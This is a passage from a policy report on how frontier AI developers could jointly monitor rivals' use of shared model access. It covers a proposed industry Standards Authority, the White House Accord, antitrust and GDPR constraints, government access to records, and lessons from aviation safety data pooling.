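thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors get access chosen for each project instead of an employee's access. Apollo's own title, with its "towards", seems to concede as much. For monitoring end use this matters a good deal. A company that picks which training runs an evaluator may examine can leave out the one that contains a rival's answers. It might even do so innocently, because the project on the evaluator's list was a different one.

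### The proposed Standards Authority

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a body to test the most powerful systems before release, modelled on FINRA, through which US brokers regulate themselves. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the work would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

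The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch the new body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted the government involved. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan adds that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers.

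李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays more of The Information's account. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what developers must do to keep their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

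Two of these functions could cover shared access, although none is meant for it. A developer's promise to use a rival's model only for safety tests is a voluntary commitment, so the Authority could define what keeping that promise involves, such as deleting the model's answers by a certain date and letting an auditor check. Accreditation would also give the Authority some power over evaluators, because it could withdraw accreditation from any that misused their access. It would have less power over the founding companies, which would probably be paying for it.

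The developers are also trying to make outside checks more uniform. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a project to write open specifications that third parties can use to check whether systems meet a standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer should have at least one qualified independent evaluator review its risk reports, with governments and industry setting the standards for evaluators. A specification for usage records could also help, because a monitor can't easily combine logs when each supplier uses its own format.

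#### Who would belong

李 names several people the working group had discussed for senior posts, though it had not approached all of them. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but if Barnes took the post, the Authority would get scientific advice from the head of an organisation it might have to accredit. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid in a small field, so the Authority would need rules about who steps aside from which decisions.

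The arguments over membership are more serious. The Authority would set the threshold for which models it assesses, so its founders would have a large say in which competitors it covers. The first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the Authority could assess them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-model developers who had no part in writing the standards.

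Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, so wider membership and independent directors might partly satisfy him. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes any industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Changing the membership rules would therefore not resolve his objection.

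Meta has joined the Forum's exchange and METR's pilot, so it seems willing to take part in narrow arrangements with a defined purpose even though it rejects a general authority. That is a reason to set up joint monitoring through specific access agreements first. A scheme that depended on the Authority would not cover the access that companies outside the Authority grant one another.

### The White House Accord

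Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, committing to internal controls and outside auditors. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA reported.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways |
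| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The controls, and therefore the auditor's job, concern what a company's own models do, but they could still produce evidence about shared access. A log of every outside system that a developer's AI agents connect to would include any calls they made to a rival's API. The recipient would then have its own usage record to compare with the supplier's, and a mismatch might reveal an undeclared account. The log would not show what the agents did with the answers.

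Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the Accord and the Forum, and they are the four companies that took part in METR's pilot. SpaceX signed the Accord but was not among the six companies in the Forum's exchange, so OpenAI could not have used that exchange to raise its complaints about xAI directly with SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft share information through the Forum and rent out computing power on a large scale, but they were not among the Accord's signatories at the December meeting.

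Each signatory will hire its own auditor and answer to its own board, and the White House's statement mentions no exchange of findings between companies. But if two signatories that tested each other's models chose the same auditor, that auditor could compare the supplier's record of what it sent with the recipient's record of what it kept. Both companies would have to permit the comparison. They would also have to agree in advance on what the auditor could tell each of them, because a finding that clears a recipient may still reveal how it trains its models.

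## Competition law, privacy law and national jurisdiction

When two developers let the same auditor compare their records, each may learn something about the other's business. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, even when they have a good reason to share it. Privacy law protects the people whose names and prompts appear in the records. Once the auditor has stored the records, a court or an intelligence agency may be able to demand them.

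### What rivals may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to show harm to competition. The defendants can answer by showing a benefit, but the challenger can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have produced the same benefit.

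Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. Companies that know each other's plans may compete less hard, even if they never agree to. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against 18 makers of cardboard boxes that had given one another, on request, their latest price quotes to particular customers. Together they shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States. Judges are most suspicious when a few companies dominate a market and the information is recent, specific and secret. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and usage records usually have all three of those qualities.

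US antitrust agencies are more lenient about sharing cybersecurity information. In April 2014 the FTC (Federal Trade Commission) and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They would consider the purpose of an exchange, the nature of the information and the likely harm to competition, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014). Threat data is mostly technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. But the agencies, as quoted in the National Law Review, also warned companies not to use sharing "as a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition". Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*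 (2014) noted that the statement gave companies no protection from liability.

A 1925 US Supreme Court case concerned a practice close to joint monitoring of end use. In the early 20th century, American cement makers let building contractors reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular job, and some contractors reserved the full amount from several makers at once. If the price rose, they took delivery of all of it and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers' association pooled information about the contracts and sent inspectors to find out how much cement each job needed. The Court upheld this, ruling that sellers could share information to prevent fraud as long as each remained free to act on the information or ignore it.

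#### Why a joint cutoff is different

Lawyers call an agreement among competitors not to deal with somebody a group boycott. The best warning for AI developers is a case about dress designers. In the 1930s the members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America refused to sell to shops that stocked cheaper copies of their designs made by other manufacturers. The Guild inspected shops and ran tribunals that heard appeals. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal, holding that the designers could not band together to punish copying even if the copying was unlawful.

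If AI developers jointly cut off every company they suspected of distillation, their conduct would resemble a group boycott, though courts have become more willing to consider the reasons for such boycotts. In a 1985 case, a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the retailer showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential for competing. A coding start-up that builds its product on other companies' models might be able to show this about the leading AI developers, but Google would find it much harder because it has its own models.

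A fair procedure helps, but it isn't a complete defence. The Guild had appeals tribunals, and they did not make its boycott legal. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had told its members to disconnect their private wires to a Texas broker and refused to explain why. The lack of notice and a hearing was a major reason for that decision. In 1985 the court added that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal.

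#### Indicators, volumes and exclusion lists

These precedents give different answers for three things that suppliers of shared access might exchange.

| What the suppliers exchange | Main antitrust risk | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| An attack indicator, such as a stolen payment card | Low, if each supplier decides for itself what to do | Send technical data only |
| A rival's usage volumes | High, because they hint at research plans and release dates | Send them to an independent monitor that reports only a finding |
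| A common exclusion list | High, because it can amount to a group boycott | Circulate the evidence and let each supplier decide separately |

Sharing an attack indicator fits the 2014 statement well. It also resembles the cement makers' exchange, since suppliers would use the indicator to catch people who got access by deception.

Usage volumes are riskier to share because they can hint at a rival's plans. If Anthropic told Google that OpenAI's biology prompts had tripled, Google might change its own release dates. For years the US antitrust agencies tolerated surveys of prices and wages in health care if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25%. They withdrew this guidance in 2023 as outdated. It still illustrates a cautious approach, but a monitor that followed it would be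 ineffective. An average over five recipients can't show which of them diverted its access, and in three months a developer could finish training on the diverted answers. A monitor needs current figures for named recipients, which is a strong legal reason to keep those figures from the other suppliers.

The antitrust risk of an exclusion list comes from agreeing to act on it. Suppliers that each close an account for their own reasons have not broken antitrust law, even if they do it in the same week. But the excluded company could sue and demand their emails, and a message urging another member to close the account would be damaging evidence. Each supplier could protect itself by checking its own records before closing an account and writing down its reasons. This would also stop suppliers from copying one another's mistaken flags.

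European competition law is, if anything, stricter when rivals exchange confidential information about their future plans. Under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, such an exchange can be illegal even without proof that it affected the market.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

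The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow the development of AI, which would make subscriptions worth less. Most of the evidence described in press reports is public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded approvingly the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement, signed by senior staff at several AI companies, that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

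The plaintiffs accept that a single company may slow down for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do object to a collective decision, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

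None of the companies had responded publicly by the day after the case was filed, and the press does not appear to have reported any ruling since. The court will probably first consider whether the complaint describes a real agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Three executives showed that they shared a fourth's opinion by praising his essay, but it is less clear that they promised him anything.

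#### What it means for monitoring

The reported allegations do not concern monitoring, shared access or threat indicators. A win for the plaintiffs would therefore not stop competitors from exchanging data about stolen accounts, and a loss would not make a common exclusion list legally safer.

The case shows that a regulator's support can't fully protect a scheme. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and those who win an antitrust case collect three times their actual damages. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, so members of a monitoring scheme should expect outsiders to read their meeting minutes eventually.

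A badly designed scheme could also enforce an agreement among developers to slow down. Agreements to restrict output often collapse because members secretly cheat, and a system that showed every developer how much computing power its rivals used for training would make cheating much harder to hide. If the developers had agreed to slow down, plaintiffs could plausibly argue that the system helped enforce a cartel. A monitor of shared access can avoid this problem by collecting records only on the access that one developer has granted another.

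### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei wrote in his essay that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, added that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

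Lehane and Amodei may have been referring to different conversations. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint commitment to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. Exchanging attack data is much easier to defend legally.

Current and former US officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two Biden administration enforcers broadly agree with him. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws were sufficient, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety and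 security work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these views.

Stanley Woodward, who now oversees the antitrust division, was a little more welcoming. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said nobody had asked for a meeting, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

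Critics think the AI industry's request for an antitrust waiver has more to do with market power than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

#### Guidance instead of an exemption

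In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers to the same question from a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would still be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In October 2000 the department wrote one for an electricity research institute and did not object to its members' plan to exchange data on cyberattacks in real time.

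In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. One of the Chamber's experts doubts that agencies may do so either. Developers would therefore be unwise to cite AI safety as the defense for an agreement that suppresses competition. They would do better to show that joint monitoring reduces competition very little, or even increases it, because suppliers will more readily let a rival use a model if they can check how the rival uses it.

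Opponents of a waiver seem to have the better case when monitoring is narrow. The law already tolerates exchanges of threat data, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Uncertainty is still a problem. Business Today reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could tell each other even about foreign companies copying their models, and that they said clearer government rules would help. A review letter for a specific scheme would probably settle most of their doubts. It would not bind private plaintiffs, though Mondaq notes that courts can find agency guidance persuasive.

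Developers could also register a joint testing venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge any qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and registration limits plaintiffs to actual damages rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial.

#### The law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, and it shields them from lawsuits over the sharing. They first have to remove any personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

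These protections suit attack indicators but little else that a monitor would handle. The Act does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists, prices or plans for future competition. An exclusion list could count as both a boycott and an exchange of customer lists. The Act also defines a threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a system or its information. That definition, like the threats category in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, fits copying through fake accounts better than misuse by an invited tester.

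The Act's future is also uncertain. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December. In late November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

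A longer extension of the cyber information-sharing law has stalled in the Senate. The House's defence bill would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill had failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

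When the Act lapses, the 2014 statement remains, but companies lose statutory protection for anything they share during the gap. Developers setting up a scheme meant to last for years would be wise to write contracts that work without the Act.

### What European data protection law requires

Companies whose information sharing is cleared under antitrust law must still comply with privacy law. *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (Braverman, 2014) notes that the agencies' 2014 statement did not reduce companies' liability under privacy laws. The strictest privacy law that most AI developers face is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

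The GDPR protects information about people but not companies' secrets, so it would not apply if a supplier told a monitor that a rival company sent 40,000 requests in March. A log that links each request to a named researcher, an email address or an individual's IP address is personal data. Prompts from ordinary customers are more sensitive, because they may contain private details such as a medical diagnosis or a divorce.

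A supplier needs a legal basis before it passes on personal data. For monitoring, this would usually be its "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud and protecting networks. The supplier has to show that the interest is real, that the transfer is necessary, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the interest. The necessity requirement most limits what the supplier can share. For example, if a payment card number is enough to recognise a suspect account, the supplier has no good reason to send the conversations too.

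The supplier must also check that the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the data, and tell its customers what kinds of organisation may receive the data. Information about health, religion or politics has extra protection. Processing allegations of crime may need specific authorisation in national law, and this requirement could apply to a list of accounts that suppliers suspect of using stolen cards.

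| Who receives the data | What the GDPR adds |
|---|---|
| A rival developer | The rival needs its own legal basis and normally has to inform the people concerned within a month, unless this would defeat the purpose |
| A third party that follows the suppliers' instructions | A contract that limits what it does with the data |
| A third party that decides for itself who has misused access | Full legal responsibility for the data, perhaps shared with the suppliers |
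| Anyone outside the EU | An approved route for the transfer |

A monitor that makes findings independently therefore can't legally present itself as the suppliers' contractor, and people in its files can demand to see their data or have errors corrected.

#### Scrambled data and borrowed judgments

Replacing names with codes does not always take shared data outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people behind it. But suppliers exchange indicators so that the recipient can recognise a customer. A scrambled email address is personal data for a supplier that has the same customer, even though other companies cannot tell whose it is. Private set intersection hides the unmatched entries, but each match still identifies someone. Summaries of many users fall outside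 the GDPR if nobody can trace them back to individuals.

The same court ruled in 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that if a bank relies heavily on the score, the agency's calculation is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR allows only in limited circumstances. A monitor that sends out risk scores could face the same argument if suppliers closed people's accounts based on the score alone. Having a staff member review each case would help, provided the reviewer sometimes disagreed with the score.

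Privacy law is easier to comply with when the users are invited safety testers rather than the general public. The supplier knows which company it is dealing with, and the testers can learn in advance who will read their prompts. The recipient could give its researchers numbered accounts and keep the list of names itself. The monitor would need the names only if it found something wrong.

#### Sending the records abroad

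Personal data can move freely from the EU to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, including Switzerland, Japan and the UK. For transfers to most other countries, the sender and recipient sign standard contractual clauses and assess whether the destination's government could override them.

The United States has a special arrangement for receiving personal data from the EU. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier versions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The third has been in force since 2023. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Only organisations supervised by the FTC or the US transport department can join, which excludes many charities. A charitable monitor might therefore have to rely on contractual clauses even if the developers it served had joined.

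The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was adequately protected there. Reading records from abroad counts as a transfer even if they stay on a European server. A joint monitor with staff in Beijing and records in Dublin would face the same problem.

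### Which governments can demand the records

A monitor can promise secrecy only as far as the law allows. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. A recipient that had promised to delete a rival's answers within 30 days could receive a similar order, and would then have to break either the promise or the law. Contracts should make an exception for court orders and require the recipient to report such orders when it legally can.

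Governments can reach records through the company that controls them as well as through the building that contains them.

| Who runs the monitor | Who can demand its records | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A US organisation | US courts and agencies, often even for data stored abroad | European law restricts compliance with foreign orders |
| An EU organisation | Courts and agencies of EU countries, which since August 2026 can send many orders directly to service providers in other member states | US courts may still insist if the monitor does business in the United States |
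| A Chinese organisation | Chinese authorities, under a 2017 law that requires organisations to support intelligence work | Chinese law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval |
| An international organisation created by treaty | Usually nobody, if the treaty makes its archives inviolable | Member states may be unable to investigate its mistakes |

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud providers subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data they control wherever they store it. Whether a small monitor counts as such a provider is debatable, but that may not matter much, since an ordinary subpoena can also require a company to produce records it controls abroad.

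This makes an American body hard for foreign developers to accept. A French developer such as Mistral would be putting its safety research within reach of the US government, which also wants American companies to win. In September the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Those agencies could compel an American monitor to hand over its records, which might become evidence against the six. One of them, Z.AI, has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, and American companies need a licence to send it technology covered by the export rules. A monitor in the United States might therefore be unable to send Z.AI a detailed explanation of a finding against it.

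American developers would have equally good reasons to refuse a monitor in China. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to send its usage records there.

### Would a neutral home help?

SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, is based in Belgium but used to keep a copy of all its traffic at a centre in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed large amounts of data from that centre, which newspapers revealed in 2006. SWIFT then reorganised its network, with a new centre in Switzerland, so that from 2010 messages within Europe no longer went to the American one. The United States then had to negotiate for access to them, and later that year the EU signed an agreement that let the Treasury request data from Europe under agreed safeguards.

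Switzerland would have some advantages as a base for the monitor. European personal data can flow there freely, and Swiss criminal law forbids collecting evidence on Swiss soil for a foreign state without permission. The monitor would also need to be independent of any American parent company, because a US court could order the parent to hand over the records.

Hosting the monitor in a neutral country such as Switzerland would protect only the material that exists nowhere else, such as a comparison of several suppliers' logs or notes from an inspection of the recipient. It would not protect the logs that a supplier in California keeps itself, because a US court can order the supplier to produce them. The monitor could further protect the material it alone holds by encrypting it and splitting the key between organisations in two countries, so that neither government could read it by compelling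 one of them.

#### An agency for AI

An international agency would be a far more ambitious form of neutral hosting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores four possible institutions for governing frontier AI. National regulation would come first. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. A chip agreement would support this system by denying advanced chip imports to countries without certified regulation. The fourth is a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

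Belfield wants to prevent secret or unsafe training runs, but some of his methods would also work for shared access. Auditors of large data centres would receive detailed but anonymised reports of how the chips were used. In one version, taken from earlier work by Shavit, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. A supplier of computing power could reassure a foreign recipient in much the same way, though the check would not show the purpose of the work.

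His agency would start with the least intrusive checks, first confirming that companies had published what they promised, then trying remote cryptographic monitoring, and only later sending inspectors into data centres. He notes that the nuclear agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to that agency. The AI agency would promote the technology as well as police it, as the nuclear agency does, which would give countries a reason to join.

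Critics of the comparison say that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Belfield answers that training a frontier model requires a huge amount of hardware, which is easy to see. This is a fair answer for training runs, but it doesn't help with shared access, where monitors may have to track a few thousand copied answers that fit on a memory stick. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

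#### One operator in each country

A less ambitious plan would license an operator in each country or bloc. Each operator would hold its local developers' records under local law and answer a short list of agreed questions from the other operators. If a European developer tested an American model, the American operator could ask its European counterpart whether the developer had deleted the model's answers on time. The European operator would inspect the developer and reply yes or no. No prompts or personal data would cross the Atlantic, and neither government would gain a new way to compel the other side to hand over records.

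The arrangement would then depend on trusting the other operator. A government that wanted its own developer to win could press the operator to report no problems, and the supplier could not check. Belfield describes a related choice between an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly and one that certifies whole countries, as a 2023 proposal modelled on civil aviation would do. Occasional joint inspections could make the national operators more credible. This might work well enough between allies, but the United States and China would find it difficult even to agree on the list of questions.

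### China and the closed club

Chinese state media have objected to American companies writing rules without China. *China Daily* compared Amodei's proposed coordinated slowdown to a club that writes its membership rules "before the guest list is announced". It also said that safety rules made without China could hardly be called global, Tom's Hardware reported. Amodei's essay gave some grounds for suspicion, since it mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead.

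The criticism was aimed at the slowdown and applies less to joint monitoring. Two companies that lend each other models need rules for that loan but have no duty to invite anyone else. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Chinese companies, so it has no Chinese recipients to monitor. The criticism becomes serious if a group of American companies sets terms for everyone, for instance by treating its exclusion list as an international standard. The planned Standards Authority could face the same criticism if it accredited the only auditors that the big suppliers would accept.

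Governments have moved slightly further than the companies. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both sides announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on the dialogue's name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, in which the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue.

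Reports on 11 November quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and were setting up a direct line to warn each other quickly of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent planned to take the dialogue further at a summit in Shenzhen later that month.

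None of these plans involves usage records, and they connect governments rather than developers. But the incident line might be useful if a shared tool or evaluator failed in both countries, since such a warning needs no customer data. Good practice for testing could also include a common format for test plans, which both governments could adopt without revealing secrets. It would make later monitoring easier if the two countries' developers ever gave each other access to their models.

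## How competitors in other industries pool monitoring data

Airlines, banks and stockbrokers compete for customers, yet they share records that they do not show the public. Ansari compares the oversight of AI models in use with the regimes for money laundering, drug safety and aviation safety, and finds that none fits exactly. He mainly considers the monitoring of ordinary requests to AI models. The three regimes fit shared safety access even less well, where the user may be a competitor.

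The regimes in the table range from one with no penalties to one that can put a company out of business. Export checks are not really a pool, because the government collects the information itself, but they deal most directly with end use.

| Regime | Data | Who holds it | Legal protection | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation (ASIAS) | Flight recordings, safety reports | A non-profit | The regulator may not publish voluntary safety data | None |
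| Cybersecurity centres | Attack indicators, warnings | The centre and its members | The 2015 cyber-sharing law, while it lasts | Loss of membership |
| US banks, section 314(b) | Suspicions about customers | Each bank | Immunity from lawsuits over the sharing | Each bank can close the account |
| US export checks | Declarations, inspection findings | Government agencies | Confidentiality under export law | Loss of access to US goods; prosecution |
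| US brokers (FINRA) | Orders, trades, brokers' records | FINRA | Immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work | Expulsion |

### Flight data without blame

Airliners record their speed, altitude and control settings throughout a flight, and airlines study the recordings for early signs of safety problems. In 2007 the industry and its US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines recordings from many airlines with radar data and with reports that pilots and air traffic controllers submit voluntarily.

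Airlines at first refused to let the FAA take recordings off their premises, because the agency might then have had to release them under freedom of information law, according to the FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022). In 1996 Congress barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies provide voluntarily. Another statute, govinfo's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, keeps voluntary reports from the public. Under the FAA's own rules, published by eCFR, the protection applies only if the agency finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information. AI developers would probably want a similar law before they let a government body such as CAISI hold their usage records.

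Even with this protection, the airlines' data goes to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. MITRE removes details such as the aircraft's tail number and gives participants combined results. An airline can compare itself with an anonymous average but can't look up a rival's data. MITRE may use the data only as a joint board of government and industry directs, according to *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013).

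FAA (2020) told Congress that participants had insisted on these protections before sharing anything sensitive, and that nobody may use the data to punish them. The programme began with fewer than a million flight records and had access to more than 31 million by 2020. According to ASIAS, the first safety measures based entirely on its data, without an accident prompting them, came in 2014. This record is better evidence of usefulness than any the AI industry's own exchanges have published, though it doesn't show how many accidents ASIAS has prevented.

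#### What the pool missed

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that several datasets had contained evidence of the danger.

ASIAS had noticed some risk near two bridges from the airlines' recordings of automatic alarms that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. But these alarms don't sound below 900 feet, so the recordings revealed less about the area closest to the runway. Radar-based data available to ASIAS could have filled the gap, but NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found that nobody at ASIAS was actively monitoring it. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed ASIAS figures every month, but they were three to six months old. The Army did not take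 part in ASIAS.

Investigators also struggled to count the near misses. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates conflicted with later ones and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. One system recorded 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Another recorded 5.6 a month within 500 feet. Pilots and controllers reported an average of more than 18 close calls a year. AI suppliers that pooled counts of "suspicious requests" without a common definition would have the same trouble.

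Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. NTSB (2026) has since asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in such an event while the data still exists. A supplier of AI access could likewise tell testers promptly when their traffic raises an alarm. An honest tester could then explain the traffic or correct a mistake before either side loses the relevant records.

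Ansari argues that aviation works because operators, regulators and investigators are separate, and the collision supports his argument. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, and it had missed the risk in its own data. Some of its staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. A joint monitor of AI access would also need somebody else to investigate its failures.

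#### Why developers have more to lose

Airlines gain little from a rival's safety data. Knowing that a competitor's pilots tend to land too fast at one airport doesn't help an airline sell tickets, and a crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from all of them. An AI developer could gain much more from a rival's prompts, which can reveal research plans. Removing company names would offer little protection when only five or six companies contribute, because the prompts might still identify who wrote them.

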